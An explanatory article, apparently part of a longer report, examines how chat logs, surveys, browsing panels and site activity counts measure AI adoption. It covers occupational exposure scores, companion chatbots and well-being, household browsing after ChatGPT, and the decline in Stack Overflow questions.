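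Suppose workers translate 1,000 letters and fix 1,000 programs a week, and the AI adoption rate is 40 percent for both tasks. If translating a letter takes one chat and fixing a program takes five, the log holds 400 chats about translation and 2,000 about programs. Translation then has a chat share of 17 percent and programming 83 percent. A researcher who mistook chat shares for adoption rates would conclude that workers were five times as likely to use AI to fix a program as to translate a letter, when the rates are the same.

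Two tasks can also have equal shares of chats but very different adoption rates. If each use takes one chat, a task that makes up 1 percent of all work and has an adoption rate of 80 percent produces as many chats as a task that makes up 8 percent of all work and has an adoption rate of 10 percent.

The number of chats per use matters most when a company counts messages, since every follow-up question adds to the total. But counting whole conversations does not remove the problem, because people may open several about one report. The number also depends on the product. Anthropic found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median session in Claude Code, its programming tool, took a single instruction. Counted by message, the same blog post would weigh thirteen times as much in a chat as in Claude Code.

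Researchers can combine chat shares with other figures to estimate how much AI raises productivity across the economy. If every task takes the same number of chats, the gain equals the share of all work that AI assists multiplied by the average gain per task, with each task weighted by its chat share. For example, if half of all chats concern a task where AI makes people 20 percent more productive and half concern one where it makes them 10 percent more productive, the average gain is 15 percent. If AI assists a tenth of all work, productivity across the economy rises by 1.5 percent. The chat log supplies the weights, but researchers need a survey or some other source for the share of work that AI assists, and experiments for the gain on each task.

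### Comparing the logs with a survey

Bick and colleagues then correlated the platforms' chat shares with equivalent shares from their own survey. For the survey shares, they counted every case of a respondent using AI for a task and calculated what share of those cases went to each of the 332 tasks.

| | 332 tasks | 37 groups | 9 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
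| Survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Across the 332 tasks, there is hardly any agreement between the survey and any of the platforms, or among the platforms themselves. A few tasks cause most of the disagreement. The ten largest tasks make up 46 to 61 percent of use on each platform but 22 percent in the survey, and a single task accounts for half or more of the total squared difference between the survey and each platform. When Bick and colleagues compared only the order of the tasks, the correlations were much higher, at 0.35 to 0.57 between the survey and the platforms and 0.62 to 0.69 between the platforms. The sources therefore agree moderately well on which tasks are more common, but not on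 how much of total use the most common ones make up.

The task "Edit written materials or documents" shows how this happens. It makes up 15.1 percent of ChatGPT use and 0.1 percent of AI use in the survey, and O\*NET lists it for occupations that employ only 2.4 percent of workers. Far more people than that edit text at work, but O\*NET usually describes a task by its purpose, so a lawyer's editing is part of drafting legal documents and a scientist's is part of writing up research. Someone who pastes in a paragraph and asks for better wording rarely mentions that purpose. The model that labels the chat therefore assigns it to the editing task, which collects chats from every profession.

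Work on data has the same problem. One of the main O\*NET activities for economics professors is "Research topics in area of expertise", which includes analysing data. If a professor asks a chatbot to help with a data set, the label should be research, but the model may well pick an activity about finding trends in data, which O\*NET does not list for economics professors. The most common AI-assisted task in the survey, "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures", accounts for 4.1 percent of AI use there but 0.0 percent in OpenAI's data, because people hardly ever tell a chatbot that they are directing operations when they ask it to write an email.

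If the model only confuses neighbouring tasks, merging them should help, because the right and wrong labels will often fall into the same larger group. The table shows that merging helps somewhat. With nine groups, OpenAI's and Anthropic's data agree closely, although one or two groups can largely determine a correlation across only nine. The survey's correlation with either company's data stays below 0.6, and Microsoft's data still differ from all the others. Microsoft's Copilot grew out of the search engine Bing, and 23.2 percent of its use was for gathering information.

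The dates may also explain some of the differences. Bick and colleagues used Microsoft data from 2024, an Anthropic release from March 2025 and an OpenAI release from February 2026, while their survey ran from August 2025 to May 2026. The work share of ChatGPT use halved in about a year, so these sources would probably have differed somewhat even with perfect labels.

The survey also mismeasures AI use. Someone who often uses AI to edit can't report it unless editing is among the ten tasks on their list, so the 0.1 percent for editing is surely too low as an estimate of how much people use AI to edit text. Bick and colleagues checked whether the ten-task limit distorts the overall mix of tasks, and found that the mix they showed to respondents correlated at 0.88 with the mix in the whole economy according to O\*NET. This suggests that the survey reflects how common the tasks are, but it doesn't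 show whether people use AI as much for the tasks that the survey left out.

The survey also counts each worker once per task, whether they use AI for it hourly or once a fortnight, while a chat log counts every chat. The two sources would therefore differ wherever people chat more about some tasks than others, even if respondents had perfect memories and every label were right. Because people can use AI without knowing it, Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower bound.

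They suggest still using chat logs, but sorting chats by basic activities such as writing and analysing, which a model can recognise from the text, instead of by O\*NET's purposes. When earlier rounds of their survey asked about such activities, writing was the most common use of AI at work, in line with OpenAI's logs. David Deming worked on both the survey and OpenAI's figures.

### Who is missing

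According to Bick and colleagues, 45 percent of American workers used generative AI for their job in May 2026, so any record of work chats leaves out more than half of the workforce.

Chat logs also miss many people who do use AI. The studies of ChatGPT and Claude that Bick and colleagues examined left out employer accounts, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since published some data on them. ATLAS leaves out AI features in products such as Google Docs and the content of paid traffic through Google's programming interface, which includes much business use. Users also differ considerably between platforms. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users with typically feminine names became about as numerous in 2025 as those with typically masculine names. Women made up only 12 percent of the 9,700 regular Claude users whose survey answers Anthropic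 linked to their chats.

Occupations differ most of all in how visible they are in chat logs. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compared Claude's logs with official employment figures. Computer and mathematical occupations have 3.4 percent of US jobs but produced 32 percent of the conversations on personal accounts and 52 percent on business ones. Food preparation workers have 8.8 percent of the jobs but produced 0.7 percent of the conversations. An occupation's visibility can be measured by dividing its share of conversations by its share of jobs, which gives about 9 for computing on personal accounts and 0.08 for food preparation.

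This becomes a serious problem when economists turn chat shares into exposure scores, as several studies of AI and jobs now do. An exposure score should describe an occupation, but Yin and Ogut argue that a score built from chat logs also reflects the platform's customers. They tested this on a score by Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory that combines each occupation's share of Claude chats with ratings of how much AI could help with each task. Yin and Ogut rebuilt the score ten times, changing only the chat data, which came from personal and business Claude accounts in different periods and from Microsoft's Copilot. Then they used each version to estimate how exposure had affected employment after 2022, with a difference-in-differences comparison and 13.1 million records from the American Community Survey.

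The largest of the ten estimates was 1.9 times the smallest, though they should have been similar if the score measured a fixed feature of occupations. With the earliest data from personal Claude accounts, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed had lost 0.12 percentage points of employment, and with the latest data it had lost 0.22. Using business accounts instead reversed the direction of the effect in every period.

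Yin and Ogut then reweighted the chats so that each occupation counted according to its share of jobs instead of its share of conversations. The estimated effect on employment shrank by 93 percent for the score from Claude, which left it statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the score from Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce as a whole, it shrank by 42 percent and remained statistically significant. They also applied the method to a published finding that occupations with higher scores had lower official forecasts of job growth, and the association shrank by 45 percent.

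The reweighted numbers are not necessarily more accurate than the original ones. Programmers may be so common in Claude's logs because AI is unusually useful to them, in which case some of what the reweighting removes is real exposure. Reweighting also corrects only for which people use a chatbot, not for which tasks they bring to it. A nurse who uses Claude may use it only for paperwork, and nobody has a representative record of how nurses divide their time between O\*NET's tasks. Yin and Ogut therefore present the two estimates as the ends of a range, assuming that both kinds of selection bias the results in the same direction. For Claude, the range is wide enough to include an effect close to zero.

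Mislabelled chats also make occupation scores worse in a way that Bick and colleagues point out. If editing by lawyers, managers and scientists is counted as editors' work in a chatbot's logs, editors will look more exposed than they are and the others less. There is a hint of this in Anthropic's own survey, where managers were 23 percent of respondents but the model assigned only 4 percent of Claude sessions to management occupations. Some of the gap may arise because managers are more willing to answer surveys. Anthropic's explanation is that managers use Claude for things other than managing. That is plausible, and it means that a score built from those sessions would largely miss what managers do with AI.

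Tomlinson and colleagues try to avoid guessing users' occupations. They credit a chat about programming to every occupation that involves programming, about 30 of them, and then adjust for how often the AI completed the request and how much of the activity it could handle. The resulting score shows where AI might be useful, and it correlates fairly well (0.73) with earlier predictions by experts and language models. Part of that correlation arises because both the score and the predictions start from O\*NET's list of what each occupation does. Neither measures whether the people in an occupation use AI.

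The choice between such scores could affect public spending. Yin and Ogut imagine a government that spends ten billion dollars on retraining workers in the most exposed occupations. If it ranked occupations by chat logs, 39 percent of the money would go to occupations that an employment-weighted ranking would not select. They recommend that researchers report both versions and repeat their analysis with data from more than one platform.

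## Chat logs linked to loneliness and well-being

A chat log can show that someone talked to a chatbot for three hours last night and called it "darling", but not whether that person is lonelier than a year ago. Loneliness is a feeling, so researchers have to ask about it. Studies of how chatbots affect people's relationships therefore combine logs with questionnaires.

A questionnaire alone can show that loneliness and AI companionship go together. The polling company Gallup and a laboratory at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33 percent had used AI as a companion, and that people who used it as a friend were lonelier. He gives the sample as more than 16,000, while the Russian newspaper Век gives 15,925 in *Исследование* (2026). Gallup's researchers wrote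 that they could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI companionship changes people's social lives, or something else explains both.

The 33 percent is an adoption rate, so it doesn't show how much people talked to a companion or what they talked about. Some surveys reach only users, so they can't show whether users are lonelier than everyone else. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* describes one such survey of 1,000 people who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes.

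### What users say and what their chats contain

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters such as fictional heroes, romantic partners and therapists. The researchers paid an extra $20 to anyone who also donated their chat histories, and 237 people donated 4,664 sessions containing 464,687 messages, or about 100 messages a session.

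When people had to choose one main purpose, 11.8 percent chose companionship. When they described their relationship with their favourite chatbot in their own words, 51.0 percent used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". A language model summarised each donated session, and another sorted the summaries by purpose. By this measure, 92.9 percent of donors had at least one companionship session.

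The figures differ partly because the chat-log measure is easier to meet than the survey measure. Donors gave about 20 sessions each, and a single match was enough to count, whereas the survey counted only people who named companionship as their main purpose. Still, among donors who said they mainly wanted entertainment, about 80 percent had sought emotional support in their chats and 79 percent had romantic exchanges.

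That doesn't prove that the entertainment users misdescribed themselves. Someone who writes a love scene with a vampire may be enjoying a story, as they said. People also mix purposes. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, an app sold as a companion, and interviewed 30 people. Some used ChatGPT as a confidant and Replika as a writing assistant.

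Zhang and colleagues measured well-being by averaging people's ratings of six statements, including one about loneliness and one about satisfaction with life, on a seven-point scale. People who named companionship as their main purpose scored about half a point lower than others of similar age, sex, relationship status and intensity of use. Well-being was also lower among people who described their chatbot as a companion and among donors with a larger share of companionship sessions.

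The result from the chats matters most, although it comes from only 237 people. An unhappy person taking a survey might both rate their life lower and describe their chatbot use more gloomily, which would create a link between the two answers. Their mood that day cannot change what they typed months earlier. However, donors chose which chats to share and had to install a browser extension to do it. The researchers adjusted for differences between people who donated and people who didn't, but this could not recover conversations that donors held back.

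Heavy use on its own was not associated with lower well-being. People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being in the full sample, but this link did not appear in the model that used donated chats. Intensity was measured by the questionnaire, not the logs. It combined daily time with items such as whether people were proud to tell others they use chatbots. People who are content with their lives may agree more readily with such statements.

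People with fewer close friends and relatives were also more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot. Low well-being may therefore have preceded chatbot use, and a one-time survey cannot show which came first.

### Asking again a year later

The same team tried to establish which came first by following people over time. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, recruited in the same way, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. They collected no chat logs this time. The second survey added a question about how much time people spent with others in person each day.

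People who used chatbots more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with others (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.15). Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through time with other people:

−0.17 × 0.15 ≈ −0.03

The published figure is −0.02, which differs slightly because of rounding. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. The estimate is statistically significant, but the difference in well-being is tiny.

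The paper's subtitle, "Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction", suggests that the companionship came first, but the researchers measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey. They adjusted for each person's well-being and chatbot use a year earlier, but not for earlier time with others, because they hadn't asked about it in the first survey. People who moved to a new city during the year, for example, might see fewer people, talk to a chatbot more and feel worse, all because of the move, and the analysis would show the same pattern.

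The association is much weaker when chatbot use is measured before well-being. Use in the first survey had no significant direct association with well-being a year later (−0.03). The researchers also combined first-survey and follow-up use, giving them different weights. The combined measure was always negatively associated with well-being, but the association weakened as earlier use got more weight. That would happen if a common cause made people both use chatbots more and feel worse, or if chatbots do harm that fades within months. Two surveys a year apart cannot distinguish between these explanations.

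Nearly 60 percent of the original participants had left Prolific, the company that recruited them, and the researchers could not reach them. In the first survey, those who returned had reported lower well-being and less intensive use than those who didn't. So the drop in average life satisfaction, from 4.99 among everyone in the first survey to 4.41 among the returners, is not evidence that people became less satisfied. The researchers corrected their models for such differences but warn that unmeasured ones may remain.

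A larger study by Folk and Dunn (2026), *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. It examined whether turning to AI for companionship predicts later loneliness and whether loneliness predicts later use of AI for companionship. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), the researchers also tracked major life events, which makes it easier to rule out explanations such as a move or a divorce. The newspaper's headline, that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier", is a causal claim that an observational study cannot fully support.

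### ChatGPT's logs and a randomised trial

Researchers can get closer to identifying causes by randomly assigning how people use a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined such a trial with an analysis of ChatGPT logs.

The researchers used a language model to answer fixed questions about more than three million conversations, such as whether ChatGPT had used a pet name like "honey". They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with heavy users, who had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on at least one day. They also linked 4,076 survey answers to the respondents' accounts.

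Even among about 6,000 heavy users, a small minority had most of the emotional conversations. For most of the yes-or-no questions used to classify conversations, most users had a "yes" in less than 1 percent of their conversations, while a few had one in more than half. An average across all users would hide this minority. Users who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend also had more emotional signs in their chats, which suggests that the software detects something users recognise in themselves. This comparison was possible for only about 400 people.

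*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the trial. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. They used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, social engagement with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use.

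In an early sample of ChatGPT's logs, most of the emotional signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text conversations. This difference alone doesn't establish that speaking to a chatbot makes people more attached to it. When the trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice users showed more emotion, and Fang and colleagues found the most emotional content in text chats. People who wanted emotional conversations had probably chosen voice in the earlier sample, but the trial's set topics and assigned voice may instead have dampened emotions that would have appeared in ordinary use.

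The table shows the coefficients from the trial. A positive number means a higher score on the outcome.

| Outcome | More daily time | Neutral voice instead of text | Engaging voice instead of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Socialising with people | −0.05 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Emotional dependence | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

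These effects are small. The loneliness scale ran from 1 to 4, and people's starting scores had a standard deviation of 0.77, so a difference of 0.04 is about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

The voice columns compare people who spent the same amount of time chatting, but time was not randomly assigned. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people with text averaged 4.4, so someone who chatted for five minutes was a light user in the first group and a fairly heavy one in the second. Matching them on time compares different sorts of people, which undoes part of what the random assignment achieved.

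After four weeks, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the trial had no group without a chatbot.

### From heavy use to harm

The results in the daily time column have caused the most concern, since people who chatted longer ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the daily minimum, so this part of the trial is observational.

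Phang and colleagues found that people who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), so isolation probably causes some of the use. People who used it more also tended to socialise less by the end than they had at the start (−0.22). But people who began with little social contact tended to gain some, which makes it harder to read the two correlations as a spiral in which isolated people chat more and become more isolated.

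The last result may come from regression to the mean. People who answer a questionnaire during an unusually solitary week will probably score closer to their normal level four weeks later, even if nothing in their lives has changed. A study that recruits people at a low point would therefore tend to find improvement whether or not they use a chatbot.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for everyone's starting scores and still found that longer use went with worse outcomes. This weakens the explanation that people who were already lonely chatted more. The adjustment doesn't account for changes during the month, though. Someone whose partner left in the second week might both chat more and become lonelier. To establish whether longer use causes worse outcomes, researchers would need to randomise the amount of use and include a group that uses no chatbot.

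Use in the trial was also far lighter than in the cases that worry people. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, about what an ordinary Character.AI user reported in Zhang and colleagues' first survey. The trial therefore cannot show what happens to people who talk to a companion for hours every night, and randomly assigning people to do that would be hard to justify.

### Adding the log to the person's account

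Logs can still improve these studies. They measure use more accurately than people report it, and they record content that a well-being questionnaire would miss. In the Character.AI chats where people disclosed the most about themselves, Zhang and colleagues found emotional distress in 60.8 percent, suicidal thoughts in 18.0 percent and substance use in 17.5 percent.

Logs also record the order of events, so they can show whether emotional use is escalating. For each heavy user with at least 14 days of activity, Phang and colleagues fitted a line through the daily share of conversations that showed a given emotional sign. The line was flat or falling for most people and rose for a small group. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something in those users' lives had caused the rise.

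Asking people short questions after each conversation can help narrow this down. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) did this with 992 people who sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The study randomly assigned whether the chatbot had personal information about them. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot had more to do with repeated conversations than with personalisation. A log that becomes more affectionate over a week may therefore reflect familiarity, even if neither the product nor the user's life has changed.

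Only the person can say what a relationship with a chatbot means to them. In Manoli and colleagues' interviews, people described deep attachments to chatbots while denying that these had real human qualities, and a log full of endearments might show only the attachment. Gault reports that among young people with AI friends in Gallup's survey, almost half of the Australians rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 percent in Poland. People in different countries may use rating scales differently, but counting messages would not produce such ratings.

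A chat log also ends when the person stops using the chatbot. Of the 439 people who answered Zhang and colleagues' second survey, 108 had stopped. Their logs would end the same way whether they had made new friends, switched to another app or become too depressed to keep chatting.

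## Browsing records and website activity

A chat log shows what someone typed to a chatbot, but not whether they then searched Google, played a game or closed the laptop. Browsing records can show this, and many begin before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so researchers can compare the same household before and after it first used a chatbot. Websites also count their visitors and posts, and a fall in those counts may show what people stopped doing once they could ask an AI instead.

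### How a browsing panel works

Comscore, an American company that measures website audiences, offers households incentives such as free software to install a program that records every site visited on their home computer. Each row of the data holds a number identifying the computer, a web address, a time and the seconds spent there. Comscore drops visits shorter than three seconds and tries to remove bots. It also collects each household's income and location, and the age of its head.

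*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses Comscore records from over 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024, with 42,886 in the main comparisons. The panel consists of volunteers, who differ from the general population. In 39 percent of the panel's households the head was aged 45 to 54, compared with 18 percent of all American households online. The researchers weighted the sample to match census figures on income and age, but weighting cannot correct for whatever makes some people willing to be tracked.

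A web address doesn't show why someone visited, so the researchers had a language model label 160,000 sites as productive, leisure or mixed. Productive sites include those for shopping, education and job hunting. Google and Amazon count as productive, Facebook as leisure and YouTube as mixed. Every visit to a site gets the same label, so a Google search for gossip about a film star counts as productive.

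Two of the researchers labelled the 70 most-viewed sites by hand and rewrote the model's instructions until its answers mostly matched theirs, so agreement on those sites is not an independent test of its labels. A second method, which matched sites to activities in the American Time Use Survey, gave similar labels for the sites it could cover.

### Who adopted ChatGPT, and what changed at home

The table shows the share of households that had ever opened ChatGPT on a home computer.

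| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All households | 9.3% | 16.3% |
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Older | 6.3% | 10.6% |
| Younger | 14.1% | 24.1% |

Blank and colleagues describe a widening divide, and the income gap did grow from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points. But the ratio fell, with high-income households 1.7 times as likely as low-income ones to have used ChatGPT in 2023 and 1.5 times as likely a year later. The ratio between younger and older households hardly changed.

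Comparing households that used ChatGPT with those that didn't would not isolate its effects, because other events can change both ChatGPT use and browsing. Someone who loses their job, for example, may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites. The researchers therefore used households' browsing in 2021 to predict who would adopt ChatGPT. They gave each household an exposure score, the share of its browsing time spent on sites where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the site's five main activities, such as Wikipedia or the study site Quizlet.

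They then compared households of similar age and income in the same metropolitan area but with different scores. Households with a score one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024, and their leisure browsing had grown by about 4 percent more since 2022. There was no such difference in time spent on productive sites.

If ChatGPT is the only reason for the 4 percent difference in leisure browsing, the few extra adopters must account for all of it. The method, which economists call instrumental variables, therefore divides that difference by the difference in adoption. By this estimate, adopting ChatGPT multiplied a household's leisure browsing by about 4.5 and left its productive browsing unchanged. The leisure share of browsing time rose by 31 percentage points.

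These estimates are very imprecise. The paper's test statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.1 times to about 18 times for leisure browsing. The interval for productive browsing runs from a fall of almost two-thirds to almost a tripling, so "unchanged" means only that the best single estimate of the change is close to zero.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies any error. If two groups of households had scores far enough apart to produce a 1.9-percentage-point gap in adoption, and something other than ChatGPT made leisure browsing grow just 1 percent more in the higher-scoring group, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would be an increase of about 70 percent. Children getting older could cause such a difference. Many of the high-scoring sites are for schoolwork, and a 12-year-old doing homework online in 2021 was 15 in 2024 and may well have played more games. The researchers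 controlled for the broad kinds of site each household visited and found no diverging trends in the year before ChatGPT came out. Both make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

### From hours to an efficiency gain

Blank and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient. Browsing records don't show how much anyone got done, so this figure depends on a model of how people divide their time.

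The first step is to work out how people normally use extra time online. Rain keeps people indoors, and when it raised a group's total browsing by 1 percent, leisure browsing rose by 1.37 percent and productive browsing by 0.93 percent. Productive browsing therefore normally grows about 0.68 times as fast as leisure browsing.

The next step applies this ratio to the households that adopted ChatGPT. Their leisure browsing had grown by 151 log points, which is the 4.5-fold increase expressed as a logarithm and multiplied by 100. If they had simply had more time to spend online, productive browsing should also have grown:

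0.68 × 151 ≈ 102 log points

It actually grew by 1 log point. The shortfall of 101 log points corresponds to a factor of about 2.76, or 176 percent. In the model, the only possible explanation for the shortfall is that ChatGPT let people finish their productive tasks faster.

The lower figure of 76 percent comes from assuming that ChatGPT also made leisure browsing more efficient, by half as much, which would explain some of the extra leisure. This calculation needs another number that the records don't supply: how quickly people lose interest in doing more of an activity. The researchers used the midpoint of the range they thought plausible. Other combinations of assumptions in the same paper give gains as low as 1 percent. Schubert, one of the three researchers, acknowledges in *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* that the right assumptions can be debated, but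 argues that they almost always imply very large gains.

The estimated efficiency gains may be too large to believe. The published percentages are "scaled", meaning they include only the part of each gain that shows up as saved time. That part is smaller than the full gain because, in the model, people who can do a chore faster also do more of it. At the midpoint setting it is about a sixth of the full gain, measured in logarithms. Without the scaling, the estimates imply that productive tasks became roughly 30 to 500 times as efficient. Blank and colleagues compare their scaled range with gains of about 25 to 56 percent in workplace experiments, but those experiments measured the full gain. The likeliest reason for such extreme numbers is that the calculation starts from an estimate that is too high, a 4.5-fold rise in leisure browsing.

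The freed-up time explanation has another problem. Total browsing rose about 3.5-fold while productive browsing stayed level, so the extra hours of leisure browsing cannot have come from productive time on the computer. They must have come from time the browsing records don't cover, such as sleep, television or phone use. If people just moved their streaming from the television to the laptop, they gained no leisure.

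### Whether chatbots replace search

Blank and colleagues also found that search sites' share of browsing time fell by about 18 percentage points among adopters, which they took as a sign that ChatGPT replaces search. But if total browsing more than tripled, mostly because of leisure browsing, search's share could fall that much without anyone searching less.

Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, counted visits instead. They also used Comscore data, and found 4,394 people who began using a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024 and used it for at least three consecutive weeks. Each week, they compared these people with others who had not yet started. After adoption, people visited more distinct websites, and the increase lasted through the next 12 weeks. Searches rose briefly and then declined, but the estimates for the later weeks are too noisy to show whether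 they fell below their earlier level.

The timing of chatbot adoption isn't random, since a task such as planning a move or writing a dissertation may lead someone to try ChatGPT, search more and visit more sites. The researchers acknowledge this and treat their results as a description of what happens around adoption. Another study of Comscore data, by Padilla and colleagues, found that after adoption people made fewer Google searches for information, while searches meant only to reach a particular site held steady.

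Gholami and colleagues recruited 308 people, mostly through Facebook advertisements, who installed a browser extension for three months in 2025. The extension recorded the full content of pages, including chats. Among participants who used chatbots, only about 8 percent of browsing sessions involved one. In sessions with both a chatbot and a search engine, people visited 21 different sites on average, compared with 17 with search alone and about 6 with a chatbot alone. People may use both tools and visit more sites when they have bigger tasks.

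Publishers worry that chatbots will send everyone to the same few websites. One study measured concentration by squaring each site's share of visits and adding the results, which gives 1 if all visits go to one site and 0.5 if two sites split them evenly. This index averaged 0.639 in the five minutes after a chatbot query and 0.644 after a search by the same people, which is practically the same. But the index describes each person's next few clicks, so it would be the same whether chatbots sent a million people to the same two sites or sent each person to a different pair. The result therefore doesn't settle whether traffic across the whole web is becoming more concentrated.

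### What a meter on a computer misses

Browser records can miss much of people's AI use. In March 2025, 13 percent of Pew Research Center's panel of 900 adults visited the website of a chatbot or another AI tool. In a Pew survey seven months earlier, a third of American adults said they had used a chatbot at some point. Some of those people had presumably tried one and stopped, but the panel's record also missed phone apps and work computers, because it covered only web browsers on the personal devices that people had registered. The Comscore study of households has the same gaps, and its researchers treat their adoption rates as a lower bound.

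AI answers inside ordinary websites can't be identified from the address, which stays the same whether or not AI wrote part of the page. To detect them, Pew ran a script that loaded each address and checked the text a visitor might have seen. Pew found that about six in ten of the panel had come across AI search summaries, over four times as many as had visited an AI tool. The script could detect summaries only on Google, and a page may look different when a script opens it later.

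*Network Traffic as a Scalable Ethnographic Lens* (Hu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to include phones and apps. The researchers recruited graduate engineering students, who agreed to connect their own phones and laptops through a virtual private network, which routes a device's internet traffic through one server. For three weeks the server logged which services each of 203 devices contacted, when, and how much data passed, but not the content. Students could switch the connection off, and they received course credit for keeping it on.

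AI use rose in the last week of term from about one hour a day per device to more than seven at the peak, though few students mentioned this when asked. The rise is probably real, but the seven-hour figure may be too high. The software treated connections less than a few minutes apart as one continuous session, and an open tab can exchange data while the user is asleep. The paper gives the cut-off between sessions as five minutes in one place and ten in another.

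Use of Google's Gemini was the hardest to measure. Google's search pages now include answers from Gemini, so the researchers counted traffic to google.com as Gemini use. By this count, the device with the most AI traffic had about 80,000 connections to Gemini and 15,000 to ChatGPT. The researchers left Gemini out of their totals for time spent, but the finding that 89 percent of devices contacted an AI service appears to include it. Server names don't show whether someone read an AI answer or looked up a bus timetable, or whether a student asked ChatGPT to explain a proof or to write an assignment.

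Of the 18 students the researchers interviewed, 10 said that being watched had changed their online behaviour, especially early on. One switched the connection off before visiting pornography sites. Another used private browsing, which would not have hidden anything from the server.

Both Comscore studies stop at the end of 2024, when no chatbot was among the panel's 20 most visited sites, though ChatGPT was in the top 20 in Gholami and colleagues' own 2025 sample. The Comscore estimates describe people who took up chatbots early, using models that companies have since replaced several times, and there's little reason to assume that later adopters changed their habits in the same way.

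### Questions on Stack Overflow

Sites that publish their own counts provide more recent figures covering everyone who takes part, but these include little information about who those people are. The best-known example is Stack Overflow, where programmers post questions for others to answer. Users asked 207,000 questions in March 2014 and 1,304 in July 2026, according to *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu that draws on Stack Overflow's public database.

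Much of that fall came before ChatGPT. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) puts the number at 108,563 in November 2022, about half the 2014 figure. Huxiu blames strict moderation, under which nearly half of new users had their questions closed or downvoted.

From 2014 to 2022, questions fell by about 7 percent a year. If that rate had continued, there would have been roughly 83,000 in July 2026, so the earlier trend explains very little of the collapse since 2022. The site also had other problems after 2022, including a moderators' strike in 2023, and *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* calls AI an accelerant but not the sole cause. A drop in questions can also lead to further drops, because experts have less reason to visit and the remaining askers wait longer for an answer. ChatGPT may have started a decline that would now continue without it.

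Researchers have tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect on posting to Stack Overflow in the months after its release. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared the site with four platforms that ChatGPT was less likely to affect, and estimated that posting had fallen by 15.6 percent. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a later estimate by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues of a 25 percent fall within six months, with the largest drops for the most widely used programming languages. That pattern fits an AI effect well, since chatbots had been trained on the most examples of those languages. Another team, which made its comparisons within Stack Overflow, reported a fall of 2.6 percent in an early version of its paper and 14 percent in a later one.

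Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, argue that such estimates may partly reflect communities whose trends were diverging anyway. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on topics such as law or computer trouble, with 90 hobby communities of similar size, where people mostly post projects and photos. For both groups, they measured the change between the six months after ChatGPT's release and the same months a year earlier. Posts asking for advice rose by 5.1 percent relative to the hobby communities, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4 percent.

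They then ran the same analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when its effect had to be zero, and often found "effects" as large as the published ones. Posts in communities devoted to idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18.3 percent after ChatGPT's release. But those communities had already been shrinking by about 18 percent a year relative to the hobby groups, so the drop is not strong evidence that people were asking AI instead.

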